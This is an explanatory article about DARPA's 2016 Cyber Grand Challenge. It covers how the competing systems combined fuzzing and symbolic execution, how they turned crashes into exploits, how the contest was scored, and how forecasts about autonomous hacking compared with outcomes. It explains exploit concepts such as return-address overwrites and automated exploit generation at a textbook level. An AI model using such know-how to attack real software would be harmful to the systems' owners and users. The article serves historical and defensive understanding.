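# Forecasts of autonomous hacking after DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, and how they turned out

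## What the Cyber Grand Challenge asked computers to do

The Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC) was a contest for computer systems that find, exploit and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran it from 2014 to 2016, and seven systems competed in the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. The winner, Mayhem, competed against human hackers over the next three days, and in 2023 DARPA opened a second contest based on a similar idea, the AI Cyber Challenge. The 2016 final prompted forecasts about how such systems would affect computer security. How well the contest supports those forecasts depends on the tasks it set, which were narrower than the word "hacking" suggests and sometimes odd.

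DARPA complained that security still depended on manual work by experts. Its *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) call the analysis of code "an artisan process" that often takes skilled people weeks or months. Davidson, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia who co-led one of the finalist teams, describes the consequence in *A League of Extraordinary Machines* (2017). An attacker finds a flaw in software already in use, then builds and launches an attack, and defenders then write and install a fix. The delay before the fix is in place, which Davidson calls the window of vulnerability, lasts days or months. Mike Walker, who ran the contest for DARPA, wanted machines that would discover, confirm and fix flaws within seconds (DARPA, 2015). DARPA called a program that does all this by itself a cyber reasoning system.

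### A name that is too long

Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) explain their contest system in *Mechanical Phish* using the example of a program that asks for your name and prints a greeting. The program sets aside memory for 20 characters. Right next to that memory, the computer stores the return address, which records where in the program to continue after the greeting. The programmer forgot to check the length of the name, so a 24-character name fills the memory and overwrites the return address with its last four characters.

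That missing check is the flaw. If the four extra characters are junk, the computer jumps to a meaningless place and the program crashes, but an attacker can choose characters that make it jump elsewhere, for instance to instructions placed in the first part of the "name". An input that uses a flaw to take control of a program is called an exploit. Other exploits make the program reveal data it should keep secret, without taking control of it.

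A patch is a change meant to remove the flaw without breaking what the program does. Here, a patch would make the program refuse any name that does not fit. Refusing all names would also be secure, but it would make the program useless, which mattered for the scoring. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the people who maintain the software, so no patch for it exists yet.

The contest machines had less information than a reader of the example has. They received only binaries, the compiled instructions that a processor runs, without the source code that people write. Nothing in a binary marks a stretch of memory as holding a name.

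### Fuzzing and symbolic execution

The competing systems searched for flaws mainly with two techniques. One was fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of mutated inputs and watching for crashes. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a widely used free fuzzer, takes an input, flips some bits or splices in a piece of another input, runs the program, and records each jump from one block of instructions to the next. If a run contains a new jump, AFL keeps the input and mutates it further. Over many runs, the surviving inputs reach deeper into the program, even though AFL has no description of what a valid input looks like. It tends to find inputs such as an overlong name quickly.

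*Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) describes a small program that defeats this method. The program reads a 32-bit number and fails only if the number equals one particular value. A random guess has one chance in 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, of being right. AFL can't improve those odds by keeping promising guesses, because every wrong guess takes the same route through the program, however close it is. Real programs contain many such checks, including checks for command names, file signatures and passwords.

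Symbolic execution handles that program easily. It treats the input as an unknown, x, and works through the instructions algebraically. Wherever the program can go two ways, the analysis records the condition for each branch, which here is whether x equals the secret value. Software called a constraint solver then computes an x that satisfies all the conditions along the path to a chosen point in the program.

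Symbolic execution struggles with programs that branch many times. Stephens and colleagues' second example reads 100 characters and goes wrong if exactly 25 of them are the letter B. The analysis splits in two at each character, depending on whether it is a B, which makes 2^100 cases, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros. A fuzzer handles the same program more easily because it tracks how often the check for B succeeds and can ignore where the Bs are in the input. Symbolic execution is slow even without this branching, because it has to interpret each instruction instead of running it directly, and then solve the equations.

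So each technique is good at roughly what the other is bad at, and the obvious move is to alternate them. Driller, which the Santa Barbara team Shellphish built for the contest, does it like this:

1. AFL fuzzes the program until a set number of mutations has turned up no new jump.
2. The symbolic engine takes the inputs that AFL kept and replays each one along the path it already took. With the path fixed, nothing splits.
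3. At each fork on that path the engine checks whether the other direction leads somewhere no run has been. If it does, the solver computes an input that goes there.
4. AFL takes the new inputs and starts mutating again.

One program from the qualifying round shows how AFL and the solver alternated. The program modelled electrical circuits, and a user had to begin by sending one of two mode numbers, 13980 or 809110. AFL got stuck almost at once, after reaching only 58 blocks of code, and the solver supplied both numbers. AFL soon got stuck on another exact value. Once the solver had supplied that too, AFL explored 271 further blocks by itself. A third call to the solver produced correctly specified circuit parts, and from there AFL found the crash. The whole process took about two and a quarter hours.

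Stephens and colleagues tested Driller on 126 programs from the qualifier, with up to 24 hours for each. Fuzzing alone crashed 68, symbolic execution alone crashed 16, and Driller, which alternates between the two, crashed 77. That matched the count of the best team in the qualifier, though Driller's builders had extra time to refine it. The gain from alternating was small, because one or other of the separate methods had already crashed 71 programs and alternating added only six. In those six, however, the flaw lay behind several checks, and human experts had been hardest to replace in such cases.

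Combining AFL with a solver has limits too. In the slides for their talk, Stephens and colleagues describe a program that requires a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the data the user has just sent. Whenever AFL mutates the data, the hash no longer matches, so even with the solver, AFL has difficulty exploring the code that runs after the check.

Almost every competitor used symbolic execution in some form. Brumley (2018), who co-founded the company behind Mayhem, reports in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that fuzzing made the final discovery of 67 percent of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution 33 percent. He adds that these figures understate the role of symbolic execution, which often reached a promising region and passed it to the fuzzer.

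To turn crashes into exploits, Shellphish's system, Mechanical Phish, replayed each crashing input symbolically to trace where each character ended up in memory. In the greeting program, this would show that characters 21 to 24 of the name had overwritten the return address. Mechanical Phish would then use the solver to find a name in which those four characters pointed to instructions that Mechanical Phish had supplied. It could do this only for crash types on a list that its builders had prepared.

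Patching involved its own tradeoff between security and performance. Some patches were generic and added checks that made any flaw harder to exploit, whether or not the machine had found it. Others fixed a specific bug. Mayhem prepared both kinds, replayed test inputs to see what each version broke or slowed down, and then had to decide whether to install a patch at all. Brumley says a patch that reduced performance by more than 5 percent could be worse than leaving the original in place.

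### From 104 teams to seven

DARPA (2013) announced the contest on 22 October 2013, with prizes of $2 million, $1 million and $750,000 for the top three teams. By the kickoff in June 2014, 35 teams had signed up, and the number eventually reached 104. Most funded themselves on an open track, and seven had DARPA contracts.

After two practice rounds reduced the field, 28 teams took part in the qualifier on 3 June 2015. Each machine received 131 programs it had never seen and had 24 hours to find the flaws and return patched versions. DARPA said that human contests of the time typically gave experts about 10 programs and 48 hours. Together, the teams fixed all 590 flaws the organisers knew of, but that total doesn't show how many any single machine fixed. The qualifier was also more lenient than the final. An input that merely crashed a program counted as proof of a flaw, and team members could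 restart a machine that had crashed, provided they gave it no knowledge about the programs.

Seven teams qualified for the final. DARPA announced that each would receive $750,000 to prepare, although the 2014 rules had reserved that prize for open-track teams because the contract teams would continue to receive DARPA funding.

| System | Team | Who built it | Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crspy | disekt | Hacking-contest players based in Athens, Georgia | Open |
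| Galactica | CodeJitsu | University of California, Berkeley, with the company Cyberhaven and Syracuse University | Funded |
| Jima | CSDS | Two researchers at the University of Idaho | Open |
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | A start-up founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers | Funded |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | A hacking team from the University of California, Santa Barbara | Open |
| Rubeus | Deep Red | Engineers at the defence company Raytheon | Open |
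| Xandra | TECHx | The software firm GrammaTech and the University of Virginia | Funded |

DARPA lent every finalist the same hardware, 64 servers with 1,280 processor cores and 16 terabytes of memory, but preparation was much less equal. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues estimated that Mechanical Phish took about three person-years of work, which a dozen people did in the last three months. They understood that the companies had kept smaller teams on the job for the full two years.

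### An operating system with seven commands

The machines worked only on programs that ran on DECREE, a stripped-down operating system that DARPA built on top of Linux for the contest, and never on ordinary software. A program makes a system call when it needs its operating system to do something, such as send data or open a file. Linux has more than 300 system calls, while DECREE has seven: stop, send data, receive data, wait for data, take memory, give memory back, and fetch random numbers.

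One reason was symbolic execution, which treats a program's inputs as algebraic unknowns and needs a person to describe what each system call does to them. Writing more than 300 such descriptions is tedious and involves little research, and Shoshitaishvili and colleagues credit DARPA with greatly lowering the barrier to entry by removing that work. Another reason was safety. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Announces 1st Group of Teams* (2014) describes DECREE as incompatible with any other software in the world, so an exploit written for it could not be used outside the contest. Referees could also repeat a measurement and get the same result, because DECREE programs cannot open files and behave identically whenever they start from the same state with the same input.

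The programs were small network services that the organisers wrote for the contest, each with at least one vulnerability planted so that there was something definite to score. Some of the flaws copied famous ones, including the flaw that the SQL Slammer worm used to spread across the internet in 2003. The programs were not trivial (one modelled circuits), but they were tiny next to a web browser or a word processor, and they needed no outside libraries. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues compare the contest to DARPA's first race for self-driving vehicles, which took place in a desert. They expected the CGC machines to do about as badly on real-world software as those vehicles would have done in a city.

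### A round of the final

The final followed the format of capture the flag (CTF), a contest in which hacking teams defend their own copies of flawed programs while breaking into their rivals' copies. DARPA held its all-machine final alongside DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas that hosts the best-known CTF for humans. The seven machines played behind an air gap, with no cable or wireless link to the outside, while their builders watched. According to Lunge Technology's archive of the event, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, play ran for 96 rounds, from 9 a.m. to shortly after 6 p.m. local time. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge CFE Event Plan* (2016) allowed about 270 seconds per round, with unscored breaks between rounds.

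All seven machines started with identical copies of a set of programs, usually 15 at a time, with new programs added and old ones removed during the day. In any round, a machine could send the referee an exploit aimed at a particular rival's copy of a program, a patched replacement for one of its own copies, or a firewall rule to filter traffic to one of them.

The referee, also a computer, launched the exploits on the machines' behalf. It mixed them with legitimate requests and hid where each message came from, so a defender could not block its rivals and serve everyone else. A crash alone was no longer enough. A valid proof of vulnerability, the contest's term for an input that demonstrates a flaw to the referee, could crash the program with previously agreed values in two of the processor's registers, which stood in for taking control. Otherwise, it had to retrieve four bytes from a protected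 page of random data, which stood in for stealing a secret.

A team that patched a program lost a round of service and revealed its fix to rivals. LegitBS, which ran the human contest and borrowed DARPA's format that year, gives an example in *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016). A team uploads a patch in round 20. For all of round 21 its copy of the program is down, so legitimate requests and attacks both fail. In round 22 the patched version comes into service. Meanwhile all the rivals have received a copy of the patch, which they can search for remaining flaws or install as their own. Adding a new firewall rule also took the program down for a round. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), the organisers who designed the scoring, explain in *House Rules* that they wanted to imitate real networks, where downtime is expensive and attackers study every fix.

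### The score

For each program in each round, a machine earned

score = 100 × A × S × (1 + n/6)

A is availability, from 0 to 1. It is the worse of two scores, one for how much of the program's proper function survived and one for how much slower or larger the program had become. The referee checked function with test requests from generators that the programs' authors had supplied. A slowdown of up to 5 percent carried no penalty, but beyond that the penalty rose steeply. S is security, which was 1 if any rival's exploit worked against the machine's copy that round and 2 if none did. The last factor, evaluation, rewards attack, and n is the number of the six rivals whose copies the machine successfully exploited. Price and colleagues multiplied the terms instead of adding them so that no machine could win by excelling at one thing.

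| What happens to one program in one round | A | S | n | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works perfectly, resists attack, and the machine exploits all six rivals | 1 | 2 | 6 | 400 |
| The machine exploits all six rivals, but one of them exploits it back | 1 | 1 | 6 | 200 |
| The machine submits nothing, and no rival has a working exploit | 1 | 2 | 0 | 200 |
| The machine submits nothing, and a rival's exploit works | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
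| A patch is going in | 0 | any | any | 0 |

The third and fourth rows give the do-nothing baseline, the score an entrant would have received for submitting nothing. *The Only Winning Move* (fuzyll, 2016), a pseudonymous security researcher's reconstruction from the contest data, uses the same values. With 15 programs in play, they come to as much as 3,000 points a round out of a possible 6,000.

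Under the formula, a patch can also raise or lower a machine's score, depending on whether rivals exploit the flaw. Suppose a rival exploits a program every round and the machine has no attack of its own. Unpatched, the program earns 100 points a round. With a perfect patch, it earns nothing for one round and 200 points in each round after that, so the totals are equal after two rounds and the patch is ahead from the third. If no rival ever finds the flaw, the same patch loses the machine 200 points. The machine had to guess which case it was in, without knowing the exact penalty for slow or bulky patches. DARPA kept that penalty secret so that teams could not tune their systems to it, and Price and colleagues concede that some teams modelled it wrongly as a result.

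The most important change from the 2015 qualifier was that the organisers no longer ran their own attacks against the patched programs. In the qualifier, a machine that blocked none of these attacks on a program scored zero for that program. The organisers dropped them from the final because they expected replacement programs to keep changing, and attacks prepared in advance would probably stop working after the first round. In the final, a flaw counted only if a rival machine found and exploited it, so a program could keep every flaw its authors had planted and still earn 200 points a round as long as the other six machines missed them.

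## What officials, competitors and commentators predicted

Most of the people who made predictions about the Cyber Grand Challenge knew how narrow its tasks were, and several had a stake in what came next. Mike Walker ran the contest, Arati Prabhakar was DARPA's director, and David Brumley's company, ForAllSecure, went on to sell the winning technology. Others had no part in the contest. Defense One, a military news site, published a reporter's account of the final, *Artificial Intelligence Just Changed the Future of Information Security* (2016). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US group that campaigns for civil liberties online, published a warning on the day of the final. The security writer Bruce Schneier looked further ahead in *Machine Learning Will Transform How We Detect Software Vulnerabilities* (December 2018).

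The table sets out nine forecasts, with whatever each speaker said to limit the claim.

| No. | Who and when | Forecast | Hedge | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walker, August 2016 | Mayhem would finish last against human teams | Almost none: any other result "would be shocking" | The same weekend |
| 2 | Defense One and Brumley, August 2016 | Machines would remove the easy bugs and help people find the hard ones | The hardest bugs would take machines "some time" | None |
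| 3 | Walker, August 2016 | A system would text a business about a new flaw and the patch it had written | None: "It's coming" | None |
| 4 | Walker and Prabhakar, August 2016 | Automation would end the attacker's advantage | Anything from "confident" to "may someday" | None |
| 5 | Walker, August 2016 | The contest machines were prototypes like Stanley, the self-driving car of 2005 | A huge amount of engineering remained | None |
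| 6 | Organisers of the DEF CON CTF, 2016 | Autonomous systems would become a fixture of hacking contests | An inference from what the organisers did | None |
| 7 | EFF, August 2016 | Worms could find new zero-days as they spread, and many devices could not be patched | "Could" throughout, and no special precautions needed yet | None |
| 8 | Schneier, December 2018 | Attackers would gain first, then vulnerabilities would fade away | "I would bet on it" | "A decade or so" |
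| 9 | Brumley, 2018 and 2019 | Fully autonomous defence would arrive | People and machines would work together "for a good while" first | 10 to 15 years from 2019 |

Only Walker's forecast about Mayhem, Schneier's bet and Brumley's product have dates by which anyone could check them. DARPA's promises about defence have none.

### Mayhem among the humans

Well before the final, Walker (2015) wrote in *Machine vs. Machine*, the summary of a conference talk, that the first machines would not be able to "meaningfully compete against expert analysts or defend production networks", the live networks that organisations depend on. Defense One (2015) reported from that summer's DEF CON that the human players thought their chances against the machines were good.

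Walker repeated the point at a briefing in July 2016. According to MIT Technology Review's *DARPA Hopes Automation Can Create the Perfect Hacker*, he did not expect the winner to do very well against people, but thought it could still be useful because the US military would benefit from anything that found flaws in its software faster. He went further on 5 August, after Mayhem's team had accepted a place in the human contest. He said in DARPA's announcement (2016) that any finish except last would be shocking, because the other players were masters on their home turf. He planned to watch the first few minutes closely, since he thought automation could have an advantage then.

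This is the easiest of the nine forecasts to check, because it concerns one event that ended within days. Walker also risked little by making it, since after such a warning last place would embarrass nobody and anything better would be a success for his programme.

The forecast about hacking contests is not worded as precisely. LegitBS's *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) introduced the machine contest to human players as "Capture The Flag for autonomous computers". LegitBS also used DARPA's format for the human final and invited the winning machine. These choices suggest that the organisers saw a future for autonomous systems in such contests, but they are not a prediction that machines would return every year.

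### Easy bugs and hard bugs

The Defense One reporter wrote the sentence about machines removing the easy bugs and helping people with the hard ones. Brumley, quoted in the same article, made a narrower point. He said a computer can check a huge number of programs because the work can be divided among processors, whereas adding people is expensive. He said people seemed better "right now" at examining one large program in depth.

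Walker said people were always asking him when machines would replace humans. He replied that nobody was monitoring a data link that carries a terabyte, because nobody could. On this view, the machines would mostly do work that no one was doing.

Neither man defined an easy bug, which makes the forecast hard to test. If an easy bug is just one that a machine can handle, the forecast that machines will remove the easy bugs is true by definition. Researchers had long thought the Crackaddr bug was beyond machines. Walker told Defense One that he had never found a machine that could work out even a drastically shortened version of it, but that one had now done so in front of a live audience at the final. By that definition, the bug went from hard to easy during the final. Testing the forecast therefore requires setting a bug's difficulty in advance, for instance by how long a skilled person needs.

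Brumley later explained in more detail how people and machines might help each other. He credited people with abstraction, intuition and creativity, and machines with precision, brute force and scale. A machine looks only for the kinds of flaw it has been programmed to find. People can invent a new kind of attack, such as working out a secret from how long a program takes to answer. Once they have programmed a machine to use the attack, the machine can try it on every program in the world.

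Shoshitaishvili, who led the third-placed team, was working on what he called centaur systems, which combine human expertise with machine power. He thought people understood context better than machines. He told the Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, that sending a user's location to friends is intended behaviour in an app made for that purpose, but a serious flaw in a battlefield tank. He spoke of humans assisting automated systems that would do most of the security work, whereas the Defense One reporter had described machines assisting humans.

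### A patch by text message

In a speech during the DEF CON weekend, Walker asked the audience to imagine getting a text message from the system that protects their business. In his example, the system had just learned about a new flaw in their document reader and had written a patch by itself. "It's coming," he said, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DARPA: Autonomous Bug-Hunting Bots Will Lead to Improved Cybersecurity*.

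Walker told a different version of the story at a security conference in New York, which Knefel describes in *DARPA's Automated Bug Hunter Could Revolutionize Cybersecurity*. In this version, the system detects a zero-day that someone used to break into a workstation, writes a patch and installs it within 20 seconds, and then asks a human to come and help. This task is harder than the first because the system must also install the patch, and do it fast. It is also more modest in one way, since the attacker has already got in. Walker gave no date. Knefel's article opens with a similar scene set in 2025, but that year comes from Knefel's joke about a company selling lifestyle goods to space colonists.

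In 2017, Brumley asked readers of MIT Technology Review to imagine a world in which a hacker can use a new flaw against only one machine before a patch closes it. Digital Trends' *DARPA prize-winning bot Mayhem deploys to seek flaws, shut out botnets* repeats his remarks.

There were good objections to all this at the time, and the best of them had little to do with whether a computer could write a patch. Brookings' *Cyber Grand Challenge contrasts today’s cybersecurity risks* listed what would happen next in an ordinary company:

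- The company usually can't change the software. Vendors seldom let customers alter the code or even see it, so a machine that finds a flaw has to wait for the vendor.
- Security staff can't install fixes whenever they like. Many organisations allow changes only in weekly or monthly windows.
- Some networks are so fragile that their owners forbid even routine scans, for fear of knocking over an old server that does something important.

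The first objection applies to programs like Walker's document reader. A business that did not write the reader may wait a month for a patch that took 20 seconds to write. The objection is weaker where the vendor runs the system, because the vendor owns the code.

Giovanni Vigna, who led the Shellphish team, doubted that vendors would trust such patches either. He said a router company would not want to send out a fix without quality assurance, because a bad one could take all its devices offline. Techworm's *Mayhem is a robot hacker and it can crack any code* repeats the remark from the same 2017 article. Brumley accepted that many customers, including people in the US government, wanted a human in the loop. He said he wasn't against it but that it slowed the process down, and he hoped the machines would need less supervision as they proved reliable.

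Tiffany Bao, a former student of Brumley's, says in *Overcoming the Human Bottleneck with Autonomy* (Tkacik 2018) that bug finding and patching were automatic but strategy was not. One strategic question is whether the owner of a machine should patch a flaw privately or report it to the vendor. If the vendor publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, then attack machines that don't yet have the fix. Bao thought the right choice would differ from flaw to flaw.

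### The attacker's advantage

Defenders have to close every hole in their software because an attacker needs only one. In a 60 Minutes interview quoted in Tkacik's *CMU Professor To Compete in Computer Vs. Computer Hacking*, Walker said that a typical hole works for about a year before defenders discover it. The best-known example was Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used security software that went undiscovered for nearly two and a half years, until 2014. By then it had exposed an estimated half a million secure servers.

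How sure was Walker that automation would change this? It depends on the day:

| When | What Walker said automation, or the contest, would do |
|---|---|
| August 2015 | It "may someday overturn" a status quo that attackers dominate |
| Summer 2016, on television | "It's going to change the balance of power" |
| 4 August 2016 | He is "confident it will speed the day" when attackers lose their inherent advantage |
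| 5 August 2016 | It "may someday" give the defence "a chance at a fair fight" |

In DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), Walker is confident that the contest will bring forward the day when attackers lose their advantage. He assumes that day will come, so checking his prediction would require knowing when the advantage would have ended without the contest. The next day's statement is easier to understand but much weaker, because a chance at a fair fight is far less than victory.

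Prabhakar spoke more about aims than expectations. She said DARPA's goal was to get past "the reactive patch cycle". She hoped the technology would ultimately spread across the whole information system, and looked forward to "some foundation of cybersecurity" once it had, but not "invulnerability". Most of what DARPA's officials said was less firm than the usual summary, which is that they said automation would end the attacker's advantage.

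EFF explained the hope more fully than DARPA did. Attackers win because they need only one flaw that the defenders have missed. If automated methods became the best way of finding bugs, defenders could run them over all their exposed software and find what an attacker would find. This works only if the defenders' tools are about as good as the attackers' and a fix reaches the vulnerable machine before the attack does.

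### Stanley

In 2015 Walker compared the coming machines with the vehicles in DARPA's first desert race, held in 2004. None of those vehicles got further than 12 of the 240 kilometres, according to Scientific American's *Robot Hackers Could Be the Future of Cybersecurity*. By August 2016 he was comparing the machines with Stanley, the Stanford University car that won the second race in 2005. Stanley took nearly seven hours to finish the 132-mile course, an average of less than 20 miles an hour, but Walker credited it with changing what people believed possible. "We're at that same moment with autonomous cyberdefence," he told the Deccan Herald.

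Walker used the comparison as much to lower expectations as to raise them. In the speech, as reported by the U.S. Department of Defense, he said Stanley was not a particularly good self-driving car by 2016 standards. It was full of computers and sensors but could not drive on streets or handle traffic. The contest machines were similarly limited. They needed enormous computing power even for DECREE's small programs, and the bugs they found were less complex than real ones. He said a huge amount of engineering lay between these prototypes and a system that could guard a working network.

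He did not say how long the engineering would take, but the history of the cars allows a rough calculation. Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless-car project, began charging passengers near Phoenix in December 2018, at first with safety drivers. In October 2020 it opened driverless rides there to the public. Walker put the arrival earlier, saying in August 2016 that technology descended from Stanley was already driving itself on American streets, though nobody could yet buy such a ride.

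| Milestone for cars | Year | Years after Stanley | Same interval after the 2016 final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker says the technology is driving on American streets | 2016 | 11 | 2027 |
| First paid rides, with safety drivers | 2018 | 13 | 2029 |
| Driverless rides open to the public in one area | 2020 | 15 | 2031 |

During 2025 Waymo was giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in several US cities.

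Whichever of these milestones is used, Walker's comparison would not have led a careful listener to expect working systems within a few years. But the comparison is only a rough guide. Unlike roads, attackers adapt when defences improve, and they can use the same tools, which could make cyberdefence slower to arrive. Cyberdefence could also spread faster, because a company can copy a program to a million computers overnight, while a driverless service needs a new vehicle for every few passengers. The comparison doesn't show which of these effects is larger.

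### Worms and devices nobody can patch

Walker's critics worried more about who else would use the technology than about delay. In July 2016 Walker played down the danger, telling MIT Technology Review that it was unclear whether the techniques would work on real software and that DARPA wanted them to spread widely. He argued that if everyone had the technology, misuse would not be feasible, "because the bugs that will be found will already have been patched".

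EFF attacked that last step. In a post of 4 August, it called the contest "very cool, very innovative" and said that it "could have been a little dangerous". It was worried about a new version of the Morris worm, a program that spread itself from computer to computer across the early internet in 1988. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of exploits, so defenders can stop it by closing those holes, but a worm with the abilities of a contest machine could look for new zero-days on each system it reached. EFF thought someone might even create one by accident.

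EFF gave several reasons why a machine that patched devices as fast as the worm attacked them would often fail as a defence. Some small devices hold their software on a chip that can be updated only by plugging in a cable. Others could accept updates over the internet, but the manufacturer never built a way to send them. Many devices also stay in use long after the manufacturer has stopped updating them.

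A company could instead use a network filter to block attacks before they reach the device. The filter must be able to read the traffic, so the traffic must either be unencrypted or pass through a firewall that the network's owner has set its machines to let decrypt it. EFF considered both arrangements security problems in themselves.

EFF also made an economic argument, which is probably the strongest part of the post. Finding a flaw in an internet-connected thermostat that few people own might take a skilled hacker days or weeks, and the reward would be control of a small number of thermostats, so sophisticated attackers don't bother. A tool that finds flaws in anything it encounters would remove most of that work. An attacker could then go after every device built around a certain type of processor, including unpopular ones that weren't worth attacking before.

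A few weeks after the final, researchers at the telecommunications company Level 3 reported that attackers had taken over as many as a million devices, mostly security cameras and video recorders, to attack websites. This supports EFF's point about neglected devices, but it isn't evidence for or against the worm that finds its own zero-days.

EFF's post described the contest as only an incremental step beyond the fuzzing that Google and Microsoft already did. EFF did not want the research to stop, and doubted that anyone could stop it. It thought extreme precautions were probably unnecessary for the time being, because the contest tools worked only on DECREE. But it worried about what could happen a few years later if new rounds of the contest moved to ordinary programs.

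EFF proposed that researchers set their own rules before then, modeled on the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where geneticists agreed on safety precautions for their experiments. EFF wanted security researchers to ask how hard it would be to turn a defensive tool into an attacking one, how easily people could patch the systems it targeted, and what would happen if an enemy state or a criminal group got the code. Precautions would then increase with the risk, as they do in biology laboratories, up to working only on machines with no outside connection.

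Walker and EFF disagreed more about patching than about the machines. Wide access to the tools helps defenders if nearly everything they find gets fixed, but it helps only attackers if the device can't be fixed.

### Schneier's two stages

Schneier accepted both parts of that argument and put them in order. He argued that buyers won't pay for quality, so companies release programs quickly and cheaply, and any large modern program contains hundreds or thousands of bugs, some of which an attacker can use. Because searching code for them line by line is tedious, he thought machine learning, in which a computer learns patterns from examples, would suit the job.

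Automated flaw-finding favors attackers once a program is in use, because they can exploit a flaw immediately, while defenders still have to write a patch or block the attack. Before release, it favors developers, who can fix the flaw before any attacker can exploit it. Schneier expected developers to have flaw-finders built into their compilers, the tools that turn source code into a finished program. He predicted that in "a decade or so", around 2028, people would look back on software vulnerabilities as a strange feature of the past.

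He predicted that getting there would be "a dangerous ride", because people would first turn the new tools on all existing software. Like EFF, he pointed to connected devices that had no engineers to write patches and no way to install them.

Schneier did not say how long the dangerous stage would last. His prediction that vulnerabilities would eventually disappear also has a gap, because a vulnerability finder in every compiler would achieve this only if it caught nearly everything an attacker's finder could. The attacker may have a newer tool or more money to run it. Schneier allowed for some of this at the end of the essay, where he said he expected AI systems to devise more advanced attacks.

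Schneier's 2018 essay is not strictly a forecast about the contest's technology, which relied mainly on fuzzing and symbolic execution. He made that connection later, in *Robot Hacking Games* (Schneier, 2022), where he recalled thinking after Mayhem's match against humans that it was "only a matter of time" before machines caught up, as they had at chess and go. He had reasoned that the underlying technologies would keep improving while people stayed much the same. Because he wrote this six years after the match, the 2018 essay is better evidence of what he expected in advance.

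### Brumley on people and machines

Brumley talked about the future more often than anyone else, and his views on the role of people are hard to reconcile. In July 2016, according to Tkacik, writing for Brumley's university, Brumley said automated bug-finding would not replace people. Humans would always have the necessary expertise and creativity, he said, while automation supplied speed and scale. He also thought the field needed more experts.

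Eighteen months later, in the talk summary *The Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, Brumley (2018) argued that "we need to move to a fully autonomous world for software security". He also predicted that Mayhem and systems like it would change the security landscape "in the next decade". His reasoning was that a new app appeared in the main app stores every 13 seconds, and people could not check them all.

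In a January 2019 article for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, he predicted that systems like Mayhem would work alongside human experts for "a good while to come", and that in the "more distant future" machine intelligence would "handle the job alone". *Engineers Automate Software Exploitation and Patching*, a forum post by AlphaAtlas, reproduces this passage, which ends the article.

The 2016 remark is a university writer's paraphrase and may have been about jobs in general, including those of the people who build the machines. The 2019 article is about checking and repairing software. Both could be true if people still designed the systems but no longer supervised them. But the word "always", if Brumley used it, is hard to reconcile with machines that work alone. The simplest explanation is that he became more ambitious after winning.

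Brumley finally gave a date in June 2019, on ForAllSecure's *Open Source Security Podcast EP. 151* (2019). Kurt Seifried, one of the hosts, said that DARPA's driverless car races were 15 years in the past and that the cars would need another 10 or 20 years to be ready. He asked whether automated security would follow the same timetable. Brumley said that 10 to 15 years was probably about right, and that in 15 years anyone would be able to buy a "self-defending computer system". Counting from 2019, that means 2029 to 2034, a faster timetable than the 25 to 35 years in all that Seifried allowed for the cars.

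Brumley also said on the podcast that such a product should detect a flaw, fix it and install the patch, all in under a minute. He said ForAllSecure was trying to sell some of what the contest had demonstrated, but "definitely not everything". One obstacle was that many potential customers had no automated tests, so a machine could not check whether its patch had broken something. One company tested its software by putting it on a vehicle and flying it, and Brumley told them his technology was probably not for them.

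As a founder seeking customers, he had a commercial reason to be optimistic, yet he said the full product was 10 or 15 years away, so his estimate deserves some weight.

### Did the experts say it would happen soon?

The people whose views were being reported in 2016 had usually made milder predictions than the coverage implied, but some headlines suggested that experts expected rapid change. Brookings began its commentary with a Wired headline, *Hackers Don't Have to Be Human Anymore. This Bot Battle Proves It*. In the Daily Dot, Dickson's *The robot cyberwars are coming* told readers to expect much more "in the months and years to come". Morris (2016) introduced Fortune's readers to EFF's post under the headline *Automated Hacking Dangerous, Warns Electronic Frontier Foundation*.

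| Headline | What the people concerned had said |
|---|---|
| *DARPA Hopes Automation Can Create the Perfect Hacker* (MIT Technology Review) | Walker hoped to "eventually have a machine that can compete with top experts" |
| *Automated Hacking Dangerous, Warns Electronic Frontier Foundation* (Morris) | EFF said that the contest could have been a little dangerous, and that the tools posed little danger as they stood |
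| *The robot cyberwars are coming* (Dickson) | Walker said that machines could not yet replace security analysts |
| *Autonomous Bug-Hunting Bots Will Lead to Improved Cybersecurity* (U.S. Department of Defense) | Walker said that a huge amount of engineering remained |

Some reporters acknowledged the limits. Motherboard warned before the final that the contest code could "not yet" be dropped into the real world and expected to work. When coverage did predict rapid progress, the prediction tended to be the reporter's own. The Defense One reporter, for example, ended by predicting that machines would "quickly" make all the easy moves faster than any human.

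A few experts made remarks that invited such stories. Andrew Ruef, a researcher at the security firm Trail of Bits, said in 2015 that the contest existed "to put hackers out of work". Dickson, who quotes him, gives no date by which this would happen. David Melski, whose team came second, told the Deccan Herald that automated cyberdefence was "mature enough, and it's coming".

Walker was partly responsible too. He talked about a spark and a revolution, and on the night of the final he compared the machines to the Wright brothers' first flight, which he said had "quickly made the world a much smaller place". That was the closest he came to saying the change would come soon. But "quickly" referred to aeroplanes, and ordinary people didn't start crossing oceans in them until decades after the first flight.

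## What the all-machine final measured

The final came close to a controlled experiment. Seven machines played each other on identical hardware, and their builders could not touch them once play began. DARPA's *Lights, Not Las Vegas Style, August 4th, noon PDT* describes an electrician who normally hides the cables at hotel events but had to leave them all in view for this one, so that the audience could see that nobody was feeding the machines hidden power or data. To control for chance, Price and colleagues drew the random numbers for programs and exploits from a generator with a known starting value, so that a repeat of any round would give the same scores. The 96 rounds used 82 programs that no competitor had seen.

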